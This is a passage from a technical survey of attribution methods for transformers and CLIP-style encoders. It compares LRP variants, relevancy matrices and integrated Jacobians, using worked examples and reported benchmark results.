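Removal and outline tests should agree when the model uses most of the object and little else. They may disagree because the model relies on the background, or for other reasons.

The model may need only a small part of the object. Suppose it recognises the cat in the first example by its face, which fills patch 1. A map that highlights only this patch does very well in a removal test, but its IoU with the cat is 1/3. Spreading some of the score over the rest of the cat would raise the IoU to 1, but might hardly change the removal test result as long as patch 1 still had the highest score.

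Tests also differ in whether they use the sizes of the scores. Removal tests and average precision over pixels depend only on how the scores rank. The energy pointing game measures the share of the map's total score that lies inside the object. In the cat example this share is 1.7/2.4, or 71%. Adding 0.5 to every score leaves the ranking unchanged but lowers the share to 3.2/6.4, or 50%.

Xiang and colleagues report that, on Deformable DETR, their method EIVE places 92% of its total score inside the object's box. D-RISE, which averages many random masks and so gives every region some score, places 10% there. Yet removing regions in the order of their scores gives almost the same result for both methods (0.321 and 0.320, where lower is better).

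On the original DETR, the two kinds of test can favour different methods. VPS, which hides parts of the image, beats EIVE when regions are restored in order of their scores (0.238 against 0.229, where higher is better), but EIVE does better when regions are deleted. EIVE's highest-scoring point lies inside the object's box in 85% of cases, compared with only 28% for VPS.

On ViT-Base, partial LRP has a higher mean IoU than rollout, but rollout does better in the negative removal test (53.10 against 50.49). Rollout may rank the least important parts lowest without cleanly separating object from background when the threshold is the mean score.

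Nishankar and colleagues draw a different lesson from such conflicts and recommend relying less on faithfulness correlation and more on alternatives that include comparison with known object locations. Faithfulness correlation removes random sets of pixels and checks whether the change in the output matches the total score of those pixels. They tested it on eight models. Every method's average result across the models was between −0.07 and 0.09, and a statistical test found no significant difference between the methods.

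The finding is a good reason to distrust their version of the measure. Each trial removed 224 of the image's 50,176 pixels, less than half a percent, which may be too few to affect the output reliably. But the failure of one faithfulness measure does not make overlap with an outline a measure of faithfulness. When a map highlights part of the background, the useful next step is to remove that part. If the prediction changes, the map has probably highlighted something the model used.

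The 2021 paper reports removal tests for VisualBERT, LXMERT and ViT, but not for DETR. Its only measurements for an encoder-decoder model are the outline scores. These show that the relevancy matrices locate detected objects better than the other maps do, but they don't measure how much of each highlighted area DETR needed for its label.

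## Passing relevance through every operation

Relevancy matrices track content only through attention and need separate update rules for different kinds of attention. Newer versions of LRP instead define a rule for every operation in the model and carry relevance back to the input embeddings.

The rules for self-attention also work for cross-attention, because it performs the same operations on two sequences. When a word attends to an image region, relevance that reaches the region's key or value continues backward through the image branch, and relevance that reaches the word's query or skip connection continues through the text branch. One backward pass scores every word and region on the same scale.

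### CP-LRP: attention weights as constants

Ali and colleagues began with Gradient×Input, which multiplies each number in the model by the slope of the output with respect to it. This is the same as applying the general LRP rule from the 2020 method to every operation. They proved that it breaks conservation in layer normalisation, with the near-total loss described earlier, and in attention. Attention usually changes the total because a token's content enters twice, through its value and through the key used to compute its attention weight.

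Their method, now known as CP-LRP (conservative propagation), treats the attention weights as constants while it computes the explanation. Attention is then an ordinary linear layer, and the basic rule applies:

R(xᵢ) = Σⱼ [xᵢpᵢⱼ / Σₖ xₖpₖⱼ] R(yⱼ),

where pᵢⱼ is the weight with which output j draws on token i. CP-LRP also treats the standard deviation in layer normalisation as a constant, which makes that step linear too.

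In code, this takes one extra call in each attention head and normalisation layer to stop the gradient from flowing through the constants. Ordinary Gradient×Input on the modified model then gives the CP-LRP scores. This removes much of the 2021 practical objection to LRP, which then still required custom code for every type of layer.

Ali and colleagues compared CP-LRP with the relevancy-matrix method on nine datasets of film reviews, tweets, dialogue, molecules and handwritten digits. In one test, they started with an empty input, restored the tokens from the highest score down, and measured the area under the curve of the correct class's probability. CP-LRP did better on all nine datasets. On the IMDB film reviews, for example, its area was 0.939, compared with 0.872 for the relevancy-matrix method. CP-LRP also did better on all nine when they removed tokens from the lowest score up.

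Most of the improvement came from the normalisation rule. On IMDB, plain Gradient×Input scored 0.920. Adding only the attention rule lowered this to 0.911, and adding only the normalisation rule raised it to 0.935. The experiments used text classifiers and graph transformers, none of which had cross-attention.

### AttnLRP: relevance for queries and keys

CP-LRP treats attention weights as constants, so it can't explain why a token attended to one region rather than another. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) therefore passes relevance through the weights as well.

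In the product O = AV, each output is a sum of terms AⱼᵢVᵢₚ. AttnLRP gives each term its share of the output's relevance, then splits that share equally between the weight and the value:

R(Aⱼᵢ) = Σₚ AⱼᵢVᵢₚ R(Oⱼₚ) / (2Oⱼₚ).

The formula for R(Vᵢₚ) is the same except that it sums over j. The 2 in the denominator prevents the doubling of relevance seen in the 2020 method. Achtibat and colleagues justify the equal split with Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing a joint payoff. Setting either factor to zero makes the product zero, so both factors receive equal credit.

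The relevance of the weights then has to pass through softmax. If zᵢ is the score that softmax turns into the weight Aᵢ, the rule is

R(zᵢ) = zᵢ × (R(Aᵢ) − Aᵢ Σₖ R(Aₖ)).

The term in brackets is positive when a weight has received more relevance than its size alone would justify. Finally, AttnLRP divides the relevance of each zᵢ between the query and the key, again equally.

Arras and colleagues point out that the softmax rule is Gradient×Input applied to the softmax step alone, and that it does not conserve relevance. Achtibat and colleagues defend this loss of relevance on the grounds that part of the softmax output doesn't come from the input, since each output is still 1/N when all N inputs are zero. They treat this part as a bias, which absorbs relevance just as the bias of a linear layer does.

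They also tried two softmax rules that conserve relevance strictly. One passes relevance through unchanged, as the 2020 method does, and the other spreads the bias evenly over the inputs. When the language model LLaMA 2 answered a question about the height of a climb on Mount Everest, both rules produced scores as large as 10¹⁵, while the scores from AttnLRP and CP-LRP stayed between −4 and 4. The strict rules can assign relevance to an input close to zero, and the next step back then divides by that input.

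### One cross-attention layer under both methods

Take a head with vectors of length one. A word in the question has the query 2. The bus region has the key 0.7 and the value 3, and the sky has the key 0 and the value −2. The scores before softmax are 1.4 and 0, the attention weights are about 0.8 and 0.2, and the output is

0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × (−2) = 2.

Let the output's relevance also be 2. CP-LRP gives the bus 2.4, the sky −0.4 and the word nothing.

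AttnLRP first gives the two values half of these amounts, 1.2 and −0.2. The two weights receive the same amounts, which add up to 1. The softmax rule then gives

bus: 1.4 × (1.2 − 0.8 × 1) = 0.56,
sky: 0 × (−0.2 − 0.2 × 1) = 0.

The word's query and the bus's key each receive half of the 0.56. The bus therefore has 1.2 from its value and 0.28 from its key.

| Input | CP-LRP | AttnLRP | Gradient×Input | Fall in output when set to zero |
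|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word (query) | 0 | 0.28 | 1.12 | 1.5 |
| Bus | 2.4 | 1.48 | 3.52 | 3.0 |
| Sky | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Total | 2 | 1.56 | 4.24 | 4.1 |

The word directs attention to the bus. Without its query, the weights would be equal and the output would fall to 0.5. CP-LRP misses this effect, and AttnLRP captures only part of it. In a complete model, the word would also receive relevance through its skip connection, which the example leaves out.

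CP-LRP conserves the total of 2, while AttnLRP loses 0.44 in softmax. Gradient×Input adds 2.24, more than doubling the total. This excess is twice the covariance between the scores before softmax and the values, which matches the formula Ali and colleagues derived.

AttnLRP can also miss the query's effect entirely. If the query is ten times larger, the weight on the bus is almost 1 and the slope of softmax is close to zero. The word then gets almost no relevance, although setting its query to zero would still lower the output from 3 to 0.5. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that the slope vanishes in such cases, but note that relevance can still pass through the values.

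### Results on larger models

Achtibat and colleagues compared both methods with relevancy matrices on four models. For ViT-B/16 and LLaMA 2, the table shows the difference between the areas under the two removal curves, measured in the model's raw output score. The other two models are Mixtral, a language model that sends each token to a few of its many feed-forward networks, and Flan-T5-XL, an encoder-decoder language model. For these, the table shows the share of SQuAD v2 questions for which the highest-scoring token lay inside the correct answer, with the IoU with the marked answer in brackets. SQuAD v2 is a collection of text passages with marked answers.

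| Map | ViT-B/16 | LLaMA 2, film reviews | LLaMA 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral | Flan-T5-XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevancy matrices | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 | 91% (0.40) | 94% (0.53) |
| CP-LRP, basic rule | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 | 50% (0.40) | 91% (0.83) |
| CP-LRP, γ-rule | 6.06 | – | – | – | – |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 | 96% (0.72) | 94% (0.84) |

AttnLRP has the best or tied-best score in every column. CP-LRP scores worse than the relevancy matrices on Wikipedia text and much worse on Mixtral, so conserving relevance does not guarantee a better map.

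On ViT, both LRP methods depend on the γ-rule, which gives positive contributions extra weight in linear layers. The neuron in the first LRP example has a relevance of 2 and contributions of 3 and −2, so the basic rule passes on 6 and −4. With γ = 1, the positive contribution counts twice. The shares are then 6/4 and −2/4, and the neuron passes on 3 and −1. The smaller numbers make the map less noisy.

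This change raised CP-LRP's score on ViT from 2.53 to 6.06. Adding AttnLRP's attention rules raised it by only another 0.13. Achtibat and colleagues searched for the γ values with the best removal scores, and they warn that other models may need different values. The test may also favour LRP because it removes pixels, which LRP scores individually, while relevancy matrices score only whole patches.

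Part of the large gain on Mixtral also comes from changes outside the attention layers. When the researchers replaced the CP-LRP rules step by step, the new attention rules raised the share from 50% to 70%. New rules for the products inside the feed-forward networks raised it to 78%, and rules for the routing between those networks raised it to 96%.

### DynamicLRP: rules for operations instead of models

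LXT, the usual library for AttnLRP, needs a modified copy of each model. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) avoids this with DynamicLRP, which uses the computation graph. Deep-learning libraries such as PyTorch record every operation a model runs in this graph so that they can calculate gradients. DynamicLRP goes backward through the graph and applies one of 47 relevance rules at each step.

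The main difficulty is that the graph stores only the values needed to compute gradients. For an addition c = a + b, both slopes are 1, so the graph stores neither a nor b, but the relevance rule requires both. DynamicLRP therefore leaves a placeholder, called a promise, and continues backward until it finds stored values from which it can recompute a and b. It then completes the postponed steps. Additions are common in transformers because every skip connection is one. ViT-B/16 needs 224 promises for a graph of 779 operations.

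Lee and Millan Arias checked the graphs of 15 architectures. Besides common language and vision models, these included the speech models Whisper and Wav2Vec2, DePlot, which converts images of charts to text, and Mamba, which is not a transformer. DynamicLRP had rules for 31,440 of 31,465 operations, or 99.92%. This figure does not measure whether the resulting maps are faithful. The researchers tested the maps on only four of the architectures, which were two language models, ViT-B/16 and the convolutional network VGG16.

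For Flan-T5-large, one of the language models, the researchers report a top-1 attribution accuracy of 95.06% on SQuAD v2, which is the share of 5,830 questions where the highest-scoring token lay inside the answer that people had marked. When they used the model's own answer instead, the share was 98.64%. The second figure is the better guide to faithfulness because the map should explain the model's answer, even when that answer is wrong.

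However, both figures may be high because the task is easy. The tested models answer by choosing a start and an end position in the passage. The score for each position probably depends strongly on the token there, so even a crude map could give that token the highest relevance. Lee and Millan Arias did not run a competing method in this test. They cite AttnLRP's 94%, but that figure comes from a different Flan-T5 model and covers only questions that model had answered correctly.

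On ViT-B/16, DynamicLRP and the existing AttnLRP software had the same removal score of 1.46. Both used nearly the same rules, so this result mainly confirms that the new program works. DynamicLRP was faster (9.7 images a second against 6.0) but used more memory (1.6 GB against 0.96 GB).

### Must the scores add up to the output?

The argument for conservation starts from the idea that an explanation should divide the output among the inputs. The relevance scores should then add up to the output, and a method that loses or creates relevance along the way must give some inputs too little or too much.

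This reasoning works for sums. If the output is 3 + 5, the inputs contribute 3 and 5, and removing either one lowers the output by that amount. But attention multiplies its inputs, and the effects of removing each factor of a product overlap. In the cross-attention example, the effects of setting each input to zero add up to 4.1, although the output is 2. The same attention weight depends on both the word and the bus, so removing either one eliminates it.

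Conservation also leaves open how to divide a product. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, show this with y = x₁x₂x₃ and the inputs 2, 3 and 4. The output is 24 however we group the factors, but the equal split of AttnLRP gives different scores:

| Computation | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
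| One product of three factors | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |

In the first row, x₃ gets half of the 24, while x₁ and x₂ share the other half. In the second row, x₁ gets half. The third row uses the general AttnLRP rule, which divides relevance equally among any number of factors. All three divisions conserve relevance, so conservation is no reason to prefer one. Leave-one-out scores don't depend on the grouping because they use only the function's outputs.

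Implementation invariance requires that two programs computing the same function get the same explanation. You et al. tested it on a small attention network without softmax that recognises handwritten digits. Without softmax, (QKᵀ)V and Q(KᵀV) are equal, so they could build two versions with the same weights and outputs. The AttnLRP maps of the two versions had a correlation of 0.79, and each map's correlation with leave-one-out scores was within ±0.08.

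In a standard transformer, softmax comes between the two products and fixes their order, so the order would not cause two ordinary implementations of LXMERT to disagree. But the order is a design choice and does not show how much each factor contributed, so the objection to reading the scores as true shares still applies.

Whatever the theoretical case for conservation, the evidence that conserving methods give better maps in practice is mixed. CP-LRP's normalisation rule supports the claim, since it repairs a severe loss of relevance and brought a clear gain. But AttnLRP, which gives up conservation in softmax, usually beats CP-LRP in the comparison by Achtibat and colleagues. Integrated Gradients also counts against the claim. It averages gradients between a blank input and the real one, so that its scores add up to the change in output, and it satisfies implementation invariance. Yet its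 highest-scoring token lay inside the answer for only 10% of questions on Flan-T5-XL, compared with 60% for Gradient×Input. The researchers approximated the average with 20 steps, so the scores may not have added up exactly.

*Revisiting LRP* offers a more direct test. It points out that earlier methods lose the relevance of positional encodings, and adds rules to recover it. On film reviews with LLaMA 2, its area under the curve as tokens were restored was 0.796, compared with 0.779 for AttnLRP. However, the method's final step keeps only positive contributions, which breaks conservation again. Without that step, the score was 0.759, below AttnLRP's. The recovered relevance was useful, but the improvement over AttnLRP did not come from conserving the total.

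Conservation is still necessary for measuring shares of relevance, such as how much the source sentence contributes to a translation, but not for ranking tokens.

### Agreement with leave-one-out scores

You et al. also compared LRP with leave-one-out scores on BERT, masking tokens to remove them. The table gives each map's Pearson correlation with those scores and the difference between the two removal orders for two film-review datasets, SST (short reviews) and IMDB (longer reviews).

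| Map | SST: correlation | SST: removal | IMDB: correlation | IMDB: removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0.78 | 1 | 3.14 |

CP-LRP agrees with leave-one-out scores much better than AttnLRP does on SST, but only slightly better on IMDB. You et al. write that AttnLRP does better on insertion and deletion tests, but their results show this only on SST, and by a small margin. On IMDB, CP-LRP does better on deletion too.

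They attribute the lower agreement of AttnLRP to its softmax rule. The rule uses the slope of softmax at the current input, but removing a token is a large change, and the slope may be a poor guide to its effect. The cross-attention example was an extreme case, with a slope of zero and a large effect. To find out where the error arises, they switched off the softmax rule in one layer at a time. Agreement improved most when the rule was off in the middle and later layers of BERT, with peaks around layers 6 and 10 of 12 on SST.

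The last row shows why agreement with leave-one-out scores can't determine which map is best. Ranking tokens by their leave-one-out scores gives a worse removal result than either LRP method, and on IMDB the gap is large. A long review may contain several words that support the same verdict, so removing just one of them changes the output little, as with the two buses in the earlier example. A map that agreed perfectly with leave-one-out scores would have the same weakness.

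You et al. tested only BERT and the small digit network, and they note that masking tokens can produce unfamiliar inputs. Their results still weaken the claim that passing relevance through softmax always makes a map more faithful.

### Was LRP unnecessary after all?

In 2021, Chefer and colleagues tested LRP scores only as a component of their relevancy matrices, whereas CP-LRP and AttnLRP drop the matrices and propagate relevance all the way back to the input. LRP could therefore add nothing to relevancy matrices even if a better version of it could replace them.

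The results on text classifiers, LLaMA 2 and ViT favour replacing relevancy matrices, but these models use only self-attention. The relevancy-matrix method was designed mainly for models with cross-attention, and these studies compare the two approaches on only one such model, Flan-T5-XL. There, both relevancy matrices and AttnLRP placed the highest score inside the answer in 94% of cases. AttnLRP had a much higher IoU (0.84 against 0.53), because the relevancy matrices also gave scores to many unrelated words.

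This comparison measures plausibility because it assumes that the model used only the words of the answer. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is not entirely accurate. They ran no removal test on Flan-T5-XL, and none of these studies compares the two approaches on LXMERT, VisualBERT or DETR. Running AttnLRP on LXMERT with the 2021 removal test would provide one such comparison.

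LRP may even do worse than relevancy matrices at matching object outlines. *Revisiting LRP* reports a mean IoU on DeiT-Base of 50.1% for AttnLRP and 51.4% for the version with positional relevance. Wu and colleagues reported 61.6% for relevancy matrices on a DeiT model. The settings may differ, and a low outline score does not show that a map is unfaithful.

Chefer and Wolf, two of the 2021 paper's three authors, have since returned to LRP. They co-wrote *Revisiting LRP*, which describes LRP-based methods as the most effective for explaining transformers from their internal workings.

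### Recent use

For vision transformers, researchers often combine the two LRP methods by treating attention weights as constants, as in CP-LRP, and applying the AttnLRP rules to the other layers. Achtibat and colleagues recommend this when speed matters, because the softmax rule that works best on these models is slow and brings little benefit. Lee and Millan Arias used this combination for ViT-B/16.

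In *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026) also applied AttnLRP with CP-LRP to a DINOv3 vision transformer trained to tell individual gorillas apart. They fitted a simple linear classifier to the model's internal vectors to predict an animal's sex, then traced its decisions back to the pixels. For some females nursing an infant, the heatmap highlighted the infant as well as the mother's face and body. The classifier may therefore have used an infant's presence as a shortcut for recognising females.

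*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses a fast form of AttnLRP to find which input variables influence a model's forecast. It takes the absolute value of each relevance score and averages over many samples. The results no longer satisfy conservation, since they don't add up to the forecast, but they can still rank the variables.

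## Models that compare a text with an image: explaining pairs of words and regions

The relevancy matrices for LXMERT and DETR follow content from one sequence into another. A dual encoder such as CLIP has no cross-attention, so no content crosses over and the matrix Rᵗⁱ would stay at zero. The image vector g and the text vector h meet only in the final inner product:

s = g · h = Σₖ gₖhₖ.

CLIP scales both vectors to length one, so s is their cosine similarity.

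### One map for each encoder

*No Token Left Behind* (Paiss, Chefer and Wolf, 2022) applied relevancy matrices to CLIP by treating it as two self-attention models with a shared output. Each encoder has its own matrix, Rᵗᵗ for text and Rⁱⁱ for images, which is updated only by the self-attention rule (Eq. 6). The gradients in Eq. 5 are those of the similarity score. CLIP takes its text vector from the end-of-text token, so that token's row of Rᵗᵗ contains the word scores. If the image encoder is a vision transformer, the patch scores are in the CLS row of Rⁱⁱ.

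The image map still depends on the caption, because the gradient of s with respect to an attention weight in the image encoder contains h. The text map depends on the image in the same way.

These maps can show which words CLIP gives little weight to. On matching captions and photographs from COCO, Paiss and colleagues found that nouns had far higher relevance scores than adjectives or prepositions. They also used the word scores to improve prompts learned from one example image per class. Rewarding relevance on the class name raised ImageNet accuracy from 54.5% to 58.1% for a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder. Hand-written prompts reached 58.2%, so the method mostly recovered accuracy lost by learning from so few images. The gain is still some evidence that the word scores reflect what the model uses.

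### Two models with the same maps

Suppose the caption is "a dog and a ball" and the maps highlight both nouns and both objects. The maps do not show whether CLIP matched the word "dog" with the dog in the image.

Two tiny dual encoders, A and B, each form an image vector by adding fixed patch vectors and a text vector by adding fixed word vectors. In both models, the dog patch adds (2, 0) and the ball patch adds (0, 1), so the image vector is (2, 1). In model A, the word "dog" adds (2, −1) and "ball" adds (−0.5, 3). In model B, "dog" adds (0, 3) and "ball" adds (1.5, −1). The text vector is (1.5, 2) in both models, so both give a similarity, computed as a dot product, of 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 2 = 5.

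The similarity is the sum of the inner products of all patch-word pairs:

| | A: "dog" | A: "ball" | A: total | B: "dog" | B: "ball" | B: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog patch | 4 | −1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Ball patch | −1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Total | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Model A matches each word with the right object and model B swaps them, but the totals for patches and words are the same in both. Since g, h and the image encoder are the same in both models, any image map computed only from them would be identical too.

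Multiplying each word's score by each patch's score would produce a table of word-patch pairs, but the image maps for different words would differ only in overall strength.

### Integrated Jacobians

A real encoder doesn't simply add up one vector per token, but Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024) recover such a sum by applying the idea of Integrated Gradients to both encoders in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions*. They call the result a second-order attribution because it scores pairs of features instead of single ones.

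Let a be the image input and b the text input, and choose an uninformative reference for each, rₐ and r_b. Moeller and colleagues use a black image and a sequence of padding tokens. They start from

s(a, b) − s(rₐ, b) − s(a, r_b) + s(rₐ, r_b),

which removes whatever either input contributes alone. They turn this expression into a double integral, but because s is an inner product, we can also factor it directly:

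[g(a) − g(rₐ)] · [h(b) − h(r_b)].

Now each bracket concerns only one encoder. To split the first bracket among the image features, we move from rₐ to a in a straight line and average the slopes of the encoder along the way. The averages form the integrated Jacobian Jᵃ, a matrix with a row for each entry k of the embedding and a column for each input feature i:

gₖ(a) − gₖ(rₐ) = Σᵢ Jᵃₖᵢ (a − rₐ)ᵢ.

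Doing the same for the text and multiplying the two sums gives one score for every pair of features:

Aᵢⱼ = (a − rₐ)ᵢ (Σₖ Jᵃₖᵢ Jᵇₖⱼ) (b − r_b)ⱼ.

Each patch and each word has many features, so the last step adds up the scores of all feature pairs that belong to the same patch and word. An image of 14 × 14 patches and a caption of 10 tokens then have 1,960 scores, one for each pair of patch and token. The scores for "dog" form an image map for that word alone, and adding up each word's scores inside a box shows which words the box matched.

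In the tiny model, let the inputs be a = (2, 1) and b = (1, 1), and let the references be zeros. The image encoder multiplies its input by the identity matrix, and model A's text encoder multiplies its input by the matrix with rows (2, −0.5) and (−1, 3). Linear encoders have the same slopes everywhere, so no averaging is needed. The scores for the dog patch are 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 and 2 × (−0.5) × 1 = −1, and the scores for the ball patch are −1 and 3, which match the left half of the table.

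### What is approximate in a real model

The slope of a nonlinear encoder changes with its input, so the calculation needs the average slope. For g(x) = x² and x = 3, the slope at the input is 6, and multiplying it by the input gives 18, but g(3) is only 9. The average slope between 0 and 3 is 3, and multiplying that by the input gives the correct 9. A program has to estimate the average from a finite number of points. With 50 equally spaced steps, as in the CLIP experiments, the result would be 9.18.

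The number of steps a model needs varies. *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* (Möller, Nikolaev and Padó, 2023), which has the same first author, introduced the method for models that compare two sentences. In one such model, 50 steps gave an average error of 0.005 at layer 9, but layer 7 needed 1,000 steps, and earlier layers had not converged after 2,500. Moeller and colleagues therefore start at the second-to-last hidden layer of each encoder. By that layer, each encoder has mixed information between its tokens, so the score for "ball" and an image patch applies to two positions that contain information from other tokens as well as from the original word and pixels.

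The references cause a different kind of error, because the scores add up to the similarity only if the three terms with a reference are close to zero. Suppose the image encoder in the example added (1, 0) to every image vector, even for a black image. The similarity would rise to 3 × 1.5 + 1 × 2 = 6.5, but the scores in the table would still add up to 5. The missing 1.5 is the similarity between the caption and the black image.

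For models that compare sentences, Möller and colleagues removed this error by subtracting the reference's embedding from every embedding and replacing cosine similarity with a plain inner product. These changes meant they had to retrain the model. The correlation with human similarity ratings (times 100) fell from 87.6 to 85.9 in the best model and from 86.1 to 77.7 in a model based on RoBERTa. The CLIP version leaves the model unchanged, so its results remain approximate.

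The choice of reference also affects individual scores. If the ball patch also had the value 1 in the reference image, its difference from the reference would be zero, and so would all its scores. A black ball could disappear from the map this way if the method started from the pixels. The risk is smaller at a later layer, where the ball's vector also contains context.

### Which patches matter

Moeller and colleagues first ran removal tests, deleting or restoring the highest-scoring parts of one input while leaving the other intact. The table shows the area under the similarity curve for OpenAI's CLIP with a ViT-B/16 image encoder on COCO, and the last column shows pointing game results.

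| Method | Patches deleted (lower is better) | Patches restored (higher is better) | Words deleted (lower is better) | Words restored (higher is better) | Top patch in box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Jacobians | 16.33 | 24.43 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 79.0% |
| InteractionLIME | 20.25 | 20.58 | 1.07 | 1.04 | 34.9% |
| Interaction-CAM | 21.04 | 20.47 | 1.35 | 0.95 | 54.6% |
| Similarity map, hidden layer | 20.91 | 20.60 | 1.30 | 0.92 | 38.1% |
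| Similarity map, final layer | 23.97 | 16.24 | 1.15 | 0.99 | 21.4% |
| Random order | 20.47 | 20.47 | 1.31 | 0.96 | – |

InteractionLIME fits a simple model of word-patch pairs to CLIP's scores on masked inputs. It performs nearly as well as integrated Jacobians on words but close to random on patches, perhaps because a caption has about 10 tokens and an image has about 200 patches. Interaction-CAM is integrated Jacobians with a single step and zero references. In the x² example, it would give 18 instead of 9.

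The similarity map, from *Exploring Visual Interpretability for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (2022), compares each patch's vector with the text vector. It is the simplest way to get a heatmap from CLIP, but at the final layer it ranks patches worse than a random ranking would. *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (2023) calls this problem "opposite visualization" and also reports noise in irrelevant places. This is probably because CLIP computes the similarity from the CLS vector and ignores the final patch vectors, so the patch vectors were never trained to match the text.

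The removal tests support the ranking of patches by integrated Jacobians, but not the pairing of patches with words. In the tiny example, deleting the dog patch lowers the similarity from 5 to 2 in both models, even though model B has swapped the objects.

### Which word matched which region

The pointing game tests pairs of words and regions, because it uses the map for one noun. It covered about 3,500 image-caption pairs from COCO in which the named object appeared only once. Like other tests based on bounding boxes, it measures plausibility.

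The results also varied widely between models. For an open version of CLIP trained on the LAION dataset, the top patch was in the box 63.3% of the time, and ordinary further training on COCO captions raised this to 83.2%. Moeller and colleagues conclude that the original model had not learned to link some words with their objects. Using the same explanation method before and after the further training supports this conclusion, though the approximation could also fit one model better than the other.

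About half of the clear failures came from scenes such as bathrooms and sports grounds, where certain objects usually appear together. Some of these maps may still be faithful, like the map of grass for the cow classifier.

A stricter test used COCO images with two different objects. The score between an object's name and its own box was positive in 97.1% of cases, and the score between the name and the other object's box was negative in 65.6%. Model B would fail this test. Moeller and colleagues interpret the negative scores as penalties for mismatches. This interpretation fits the results, but a negative score only means that the pair lowers the similarity relative to the references, so some of the signs could change with different references.

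The best evidence comes from replacing one object in the caption with a plausible wrong one, which avoids the unfamiliar inputs that masking creates. In 100 hand-made COCO examples, the similarity and the score between the changed word and the object's box each fell in 95.2% of cases. In a larger set with automatically generated captions, the figures were 89.1% and 74.1%. If the scores add up properly, a fall in similarity has to appear somewhere in the table, but in at least 15% of the second set, the similarity fell without a lower score for the expected pair.

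### Adding the effects of single tokens

In *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) directly compared integrated Jacobians with the relevancy matrices. They put four ImageNet photographs into one image and named between one and four of the objects in the text. They then measured what share of the scores' total absolute value came from positive scores between a name and its own photograph or negative scores between a name and another photograph.

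| Objects named | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevancy matrices | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Integrated Jacobians | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

The relevancy matrices decline as more objects are named because all the names share one positive map. With two, three or four named objects, a map that highlights them all equally can put only 1/2, 1/3 or 1/4 of the score in the right place. The test confirms that one score per token cannot express pairs, but it doesn't show that those scores are wrong as totals.

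FIxLIP, Baniecki and colleagues' own method, hides random sets of patches and words, records the similarity between the masked image and text, and fits a formula with a constant, a score for each visible token and a score for each visible pair. A pair can be a word and a patch, two words or two patches. This takes little compute with a dual encoder, because 1,000 masked images and 1,000 masked texts give a million similarities from only 2,000 encoder runs. The version in the table keeps each token with a probability of 0.7, so that most inputs stay recognisable. *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (2026) applies FIxLIP to a medical version of CLIP.

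Integrated Jacobians did poorly when Baniecki and colleagues removed words and patches together. They suspect this is because the method leaves out single-token effects and pairs within one input. In the example with the added (1, 0), "dog" contributes 2 by itself and "ball" contributes −0.5, whatever the image shows, which together make up the missing 1.5. FIxLIP would find these two effects, while the starting expression for integrated Jacobians subtracts them. However, FIxLIP has an advantage in removal tests because it fits its scores to the same kind of masked inputs.

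### A comparison with human gaze

Gerry Altmann and Yuki Kamide showed in 1999 that people anticipate what will be mentioned as they listen. Participants saw a scene with a boy, a cake and several toys. When they heard "The boy will eat", they tended to look at the cake before they heard the word "cake". After "The boy will move", they looked at various movable objects.

In *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments*, Shankar, von der Malsburg and Padó (2026) tested whether integrated Jacobians reproduce this pattern in four CLIP models. They used the 18 original scenes, each with two sentences. At each point in a sentence, they added up the image maps of the words so far, set negative scores to zero and scaled the rest to sum to 1. They then subtracted the other objects' average score from that of the target, here the cake.

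In all four models, the target's lead before the noun was 0.23 to 0.32 larger after verbs like "eat" than after verbs like "move". At the noun, the difference across the models was only 0.03 and no longer significant. A comparison using only the text encoder and the objects' names found a weak, non-significant effect.

The result depends on how the scores were processed and which models were included. No model showed a significant effect without the step that removes negative scores and rescales the rest. Shankar and colleagues also excluded a fifth model because it gave the target negative scores as soon as the verb appeared. They regard negative scores as unreliable, which is hard to reconcile with the view that such scores show penalties for mismatches.

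The word "cake" may also influence the score for "eat". The text encoder lets a token draw only on earlier ones, so the vector for "eat" contains nothing from "cake". But the researchers encoded the complete sentence, and the score for "eat" includes the slope of the final text vector, which depends on every word. Both sentences end in "cake", so some of this influence should cancel. Encoding only "The boy will eat the" would remove it.

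If the effect is real, it suggests that CLIP links the word "eat" with edible things in an image. It does not show that CLIP predicts the next word, because a fixed association between "eat" and "cake" would produce the same effect. Shankar and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the original human experiment has the same limitation. They compared the models with the published human pattern, not with individual eye movements. One could test whether the scores are faithful by covering the cake and measuring whether the similarity falls more for "eat" than for "move".

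### Two tables of words by regions

The matrix Rᵗⁱ from LXMERT also has a row for each word and a column for each image region, but its entries mean something different.

| | Rᵗⁱ in a two-stream model | Pairwise scores in a dual encoder |
|---|---|---|
| What an entry measures | how much of a region's content has reached a word's position | how much a word and a region together add to the similarity |
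| Negative entries | none | possible |
| Sum of all entries | no direct meaning | approximately the similarity |
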